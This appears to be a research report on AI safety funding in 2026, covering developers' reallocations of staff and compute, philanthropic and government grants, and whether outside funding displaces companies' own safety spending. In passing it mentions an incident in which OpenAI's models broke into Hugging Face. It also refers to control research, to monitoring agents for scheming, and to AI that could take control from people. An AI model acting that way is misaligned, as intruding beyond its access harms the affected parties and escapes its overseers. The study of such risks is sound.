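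Anthropic's November transfer is harder to classify because alignment is one of its four stated purposes. If the staff were divided equally, about 25 of the first 100 would work on alignment. Amodei's plans for that work centre on better training environments and pretraining data, so perhaps only a handful of the 25 would do research whose main benefit was years away. That is a guess, but the number would have to be several times larger for long-horizon research to be the main use of the new staff. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Amodei has to believe that careful operations and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. Someone who believes that would naturally put staff into security and monitoring first.

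Pachocki's essay explains why a short timeline might not help theory. He says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training to new situations, and that such a theory is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. He thinks that, for now, ways of checking whether alignment has worked are arguably even more important than alignment techniques. He wants most attention on the next few years, and OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment.

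This order of priorities carries a risk. Mowshowitz warns against focusing on whatever would have stopped the last incident. Robinson, who worries mostly about everyday safety rather than human extinction, also thinks that alignment needs new science. In an interview quoted on thezvi, he says the obstacle is that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort.

### Why these cases cannot isolate timelines

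Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of timelines, incidents, staff pressure, regulation, public listings and rivals' moves. If each of these six causes were simply present or absent, there would be 64 combinations. Four of the seven cases also began between August and November 2026, when nearly all the causes were present.

The cases are not independent either. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own, and Amodei then cited OpenAI's incident as a reason to slow down. Counting the two companies' reallocations as separate evidence would overstate the strength of that evidence.

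More data of the same kind would not fully solve the problem, because more capable AI contributes to most of the causes. It shortens timelines, makes accidents more serious, alarms employees and governments, and raises the revenue that makes a public listing attractive. Spending would therefore rise as timelines shortened, even if timelines had no effect on spending.

The table is also biased toward abrupt changes, because it includes only cases that a company announced or someone leaked. A developer that increased its alignment budget by a steady amount every month would never appear. Some of the changes were also temporary. Most of Anthropic's teams had returned to their earlier work by early summer, and both companies resumed most of the training they had paused. If the threshold claim is correct, the rise should last. To test this, outsiders would need figures like Anthropic's 6 percent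 for many months before and after each change, along with a record of what the company's leaders expected at the time.

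## Philanthropic and government funding: size, timing and effect on developers

Most of the staff and compute that developers moved in 2026 went to security, monitoring and the behaviour of current models. Charities and governments have no product to sell and no rival to beat, so under standard economic theory they should fund the research that developers neglect. The largest charitable funder gives a similar reason for its grants in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, where Berger and Oehlsen write that well-targeted philanthropy often responds to market failures and that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in AI safety.

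### The main charitable funders

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, began supporting AI safety in 2015. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, an undated page from before the name change, puts the funder's total giving in the area at more than $450 million, across over 320 grants.

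Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The figure rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expected it to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Technical safety makes up only part of these totals. Technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger.

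The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, started much smaller. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists totals of $1.9 million in 2019, $5.7 million in 2020, $19.6 million in 2021 and $22.4 million in 2022. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers and funders, uses SFF's own chart for later totals, starting with $33 million in 2023. SFF also supports other causes, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of that year's money at 86 percent.

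The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a bigger funder than SFF. It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", though The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* notes that the foundation did not say how fast it would spend the money. In June 2026 Zaremba, its head of AI resilience, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The grants cover engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models. If these four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million. The foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

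| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety only | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Coefficient Giving, with security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| SFF, all causes | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | – | – | Over $130 million in preparation |

Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and much of it pays for policy work.

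The 2026 figures also include money committed for later years. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI covers three. If Coefficient's 2026 grants last two years on average and its 2025 grants lasted one, it would be funding about $500 million of work a year, 1.4 times as much as in 2025 rather than almost three times.

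### How much of it is long-horizon research

Coefficient spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents in 2024, more than half of its technical spending that year, according to Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. By Berger's figures, about $21 million remained for interpretability, control, theory and everything else. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites an outside analysis with a similar result, in which 68 percent of $28 million in recorded technical grants went to evaluations and benchmarks.

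Testing is reasonable for an outsider to fund, because the public has little reason to trust a company's tests of its own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American governments were using some of the benchmarks by early 2025. But little of this work is research whose main benefit is years away.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, made in July 2026, is much closer to long-horizon work. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for mathematical theory and rigorous experiments on aligning systems smarter than people. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Even the certain part is five times what Coefficient had left for all non-benchmark technical work in 2024, although it may have to last several years.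 The full grant is up to 16 percent of Coefficient's expected total for 2026. Long-horizon alignment probably got well under 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, so on this rough comparison Coefficient devotes a larger share of its resources to work that developers neglect.

Other funders give theory much less. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round in 2026, it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has paid another $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, and much of SFF's money therefore goes to restricting AI rather than aligning it.

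### Public money

The Alignment Project, a British-led fund that also takes money from companies and charities, is the clearest public example of long-horizon funding. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had reached £27 million by the first awards in February 2026. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded the 60 winners an average of about £450,000.

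Many of the projects look like work no product team would fund. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control, including rules about what a system may remember. Physicists at Stanford are testing a way to train models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

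The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. The UK AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but expects to offer other academic grants. It does not give a reason, but one may be that the people who ran the programme left. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, founded Resolution with two members of the institute's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. More of the institute's alignment researchers followed. If that is why, a large charitable grant partly replaced a public programme instead of adding to it.

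In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays universities to study interpretability, control and robustness. Its current awards are worth about $1.5 million and last one year, which suits research that produces results quickly. Manifund's bulletin lists no European Union programme for alignment research, but this is weak evidence that none exists because the bulletin concentrates on charities.

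Fox (2025) argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that governments should increase funding for alignment research before the public starts to worry about AI. He reasoned that while public pressure was low, politicians had much to lose by regulating AI, but research grants were cheap and hard to turn into a partisan issue. He thought a "wake-up moment" was likely within one to three years. The summer of 2026 fits that forecast, but the main public alignment fund had made its awards months earlier, and no second round followed.

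### Whether shorter timelines raised the totals

Open Philanthropy was already making grants in 2016, when it thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. This is evidence against the idea that funding starts only once transformative AI seems a few years away. The amounts stayed modest for a long time, but Berger attributes this to the field having too few researchers and too little idea of what would help.

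He gives a similar explanation for 2025, when technical grants more than tripled. More capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the field was no longer short of useful research directions, but it lacked money and people. This fits the rival explanation for late spending, that the research has become more productive. Timelines still had some influence. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months, mentions that transformative AI is "on the horizon".

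By September 2026, shorter timelines had become the first reason Coefficient Giving gave for increasing its grants. It wrote that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grants had also shortened their own timeline. This is some of the best direct evidence that shorter timelines raise safety spending, because the funder itself named its changed forecast as a cause of the increase.

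But Coefficient gives a second reason in the same post. It expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well when it comes. It is also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals, which AI timelines don't obviously explain, so a growing budget could also explain part of the increase for AI.

Coefficient's total giving grew by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, while its grants for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled. AI's share of the total therefore rose from roughly a quarter to roughly a third, so a larger budget cannot fully explain the growth in AI grants.

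The timing of the 2026 increase is harder to interpret. In March, Berger already thought that people with short timelines had been more accurate than he had, but he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September, it was on course to nearly triple. In between, Coefficient had shortened its approval process so that most grants needed only one person's agreement besides the investigator's. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face. The September post does not list that incident among its reasons for giving more, but the incident may have led to better proposals or made bold grants easier to defend.

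The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) record is weaker evidence that shorter AI timelines increase funding. Its giving grew fastest between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and was lower in 2025 than in 2024. In 2026 its total rose by more than 80 percent, to well above the $20 million to $40 million it had predicted, but Moskovitz had joined as a second donor and supplied $29 million of the main round. Tallinn, the original donor, supplied $34 million, almost exactly what the fund had recommended the year before. Shorter timelines may have persuaded Moskovitz to join.

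Donors' plans for their fortunes also matter. Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away their money during their lifetimes, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching the rate of giving this requires. Their plan would have required them to give more each year even if AI had stalled. A version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on the forum LessWrong notes that all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. If fear of imminent AI were the main cause of increased giving, one would expect more newcomers among them by now.

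A funder that wants to spend more needs people who can find good projects. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient's grantmaking for AI governance, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some of them wanted other donors, some were waiting for someone to review them, and some of the extra spending would fall below Coefficient's standard. The wait for review supports his point, but the spending below the standard suggests that a shortage of excellent projects is also part of the problem.

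### Quick projects or slow ones

Models of timing imply that a funder whose timeline shortens should drop long projects unless AI can finish them. Coefficient's grants show only limited evidence of this. In early 2025 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, issued a call for proposals offering several kinds of grant, including research projects it described as typically lasting 6 to 24 months. That year it also set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams still hedge across different timelines, and it thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer.

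Muehlhauser says shorter timelines also led Coefficient towards grants that take more work to set up. His colleagues spent more time finding founders for new organisations, because nobody was applying to fill the most important gaps. They closed a call for proposals to free up staff for this work. Coefficient also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant within 12 days, though the resulting research could take years.

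A short timeline to superintelligence can favour theoretical research. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, but it is starting a large theory programme because AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems. It also argues that theory offers firmer ways to check a result than experiments that try to raise a score. If this works, research that would have taken people decades could take a few years. The plan depends on AI systems or people choosing promising ideas, and the best models were poor at judging research proposals in August 2026.

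A late rise in spending also requires organisations that can use the money, and those organisations need funding early. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Timaeus started with $143,000 in 2023, three years before its founders joined Resolution. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first class had five fellows, and it now runs several classes a year of around 100 people each. If funders had spent nothing until 2026, they would have found far fewer people to fund.

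### Whether outside work displaces developers' own

Some people in AI safety argue that outside funding changes little if it pays for work that companies would do anyway. In their view, companies spend on safety until their models' visible failures fall to a level that customers, governments and their own staff will accept, so if outsiders reduce those failures, companies can spend less.

Suppose that a company's models would cause 16 embarrassing failures a year without any safety work, and that every $100 million of safety work halves the number. A company that will tolerate four failures a year spends $200 million. If a charity then pays for $100 million of similar work and publishes the results, the company needs to spend only $100 million. It saves $100 million, and its models are no safer than before. The charity makes the models safer only if it spends more than $200 million, because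 the company then has no safety spending left to cut. Donor money similarly replaced lab money in the four-lab model, but here the company reacts to failures it can see rather than to its estimate of the danger.

The argument also applies to governments. Visible failures make regulation more likely, so work that prevents them may also delay regulation. Some argue that such work could even be slightly harmful, because it is better to see failures early, while people can still act on the warning. That may no longer be possible once AI systems are capable enough to take control from people.

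The argument that grants replace companies' own safety spending doesn't apply to projects that companies would never fund. A theory of how to align superhuman systems doesn't reduce this year's failures, so progress on one won't lead any company to cut its monitoring budget. The same is true of research on how countries could verify a treaty limiting AI. The argument therefore supports outside funding for long-horizon alignment research, even though it often counts against safety grants.

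There are several good replies to the displacement argument. Companies respond to failures less reliably than in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic moved resources after the incidents of 2026, but Google and Meta are not known to have done anything comparable after theirs. If a company ignores its failures, outside work has little to displace. Failures are also useful as warnings only while they are small enough to learn from, and nobody knows when that will stop being true. The argument's proponents mostly accept that strong controls inside companies become vital at that point.

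Outside work can also make failures more visible. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped conduct an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Benchmarks showing that a model can help with a cyberattack may alarm people before anyone uses the model that way. Testing is mostly short-horizon work, but it may increase the pressure on companies.

Fox's argument suggests another reply, that pressure may achieve less the later it comes. He expected AI companies to use the quiet period before a wake-up moment to make themselves hard to regulate, by becoming essential to the economy and the armed forces and by using AI to speed up their own research. If so, a charity that holds back safety work in the hope of a stronger public reaction could get that reaction too late for it to change much.

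Charities are unlikely to outspend the companies on similar work. By the earlier rough estimate, safety compute at Anthropic alone cost around $420 million in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $1.7 billion. That is more than Coefficient expected to commit to all its AI safety work that year. According to the argument, a charity that spends less than Anthropic on the same work mostly saves Anthropic money.

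Philanthropic funding can also draw safety researchers away from companies. Berger writes that some candidates for Coefficient's jobs could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company, and that Coefficient may raise its own pay to compete. If a charity hires a safety researcher away from a company that cannot find a replacement, the company does less safety research. Training programmes have the opposite effect. Berger reports that MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. A charity that funds such programmes may be paying for training that companies would otherwise have to provide, but it probably also leads them to hire people they would not have found.

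### Whether outside money draws in company money

The Alignment Project is the best example of outside money attracting company money. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic backed it at the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million from new partners. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant pays for more of the projects the institute had already vetted. Without a public body to find and judge those projects, OpenAI would have had to build its own selection process, and researchers might have been warier of its money.

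OpenAI also says that companies like itself should do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, for which companies often have no special advantage. It wants some of that outside research as insurance in case today's methods stop working. If this division reflects what OpenAI would do anyway, outside funding for theory displaces little of its own research. But a company could also use a small donation as a substitute for a long-horizon team. OpenAI's grant was $7.5 million, roughly what Anthropic's safety compute cost every two days in the third quarter. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team less than two years before the grant.

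Other joint programmes are also small or aimed at nearer-term problems. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and others in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but in the form of compute rather than money for salaries.

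The AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 grants totalling over $5 million, for work such as detecting biological threats and monitoring AI agents for scheming. The fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down, in the same year that charitable funding roughly tripled. The companies may have decided that charities were providing enough funding, or they may have let a small programme end once its money was spent.
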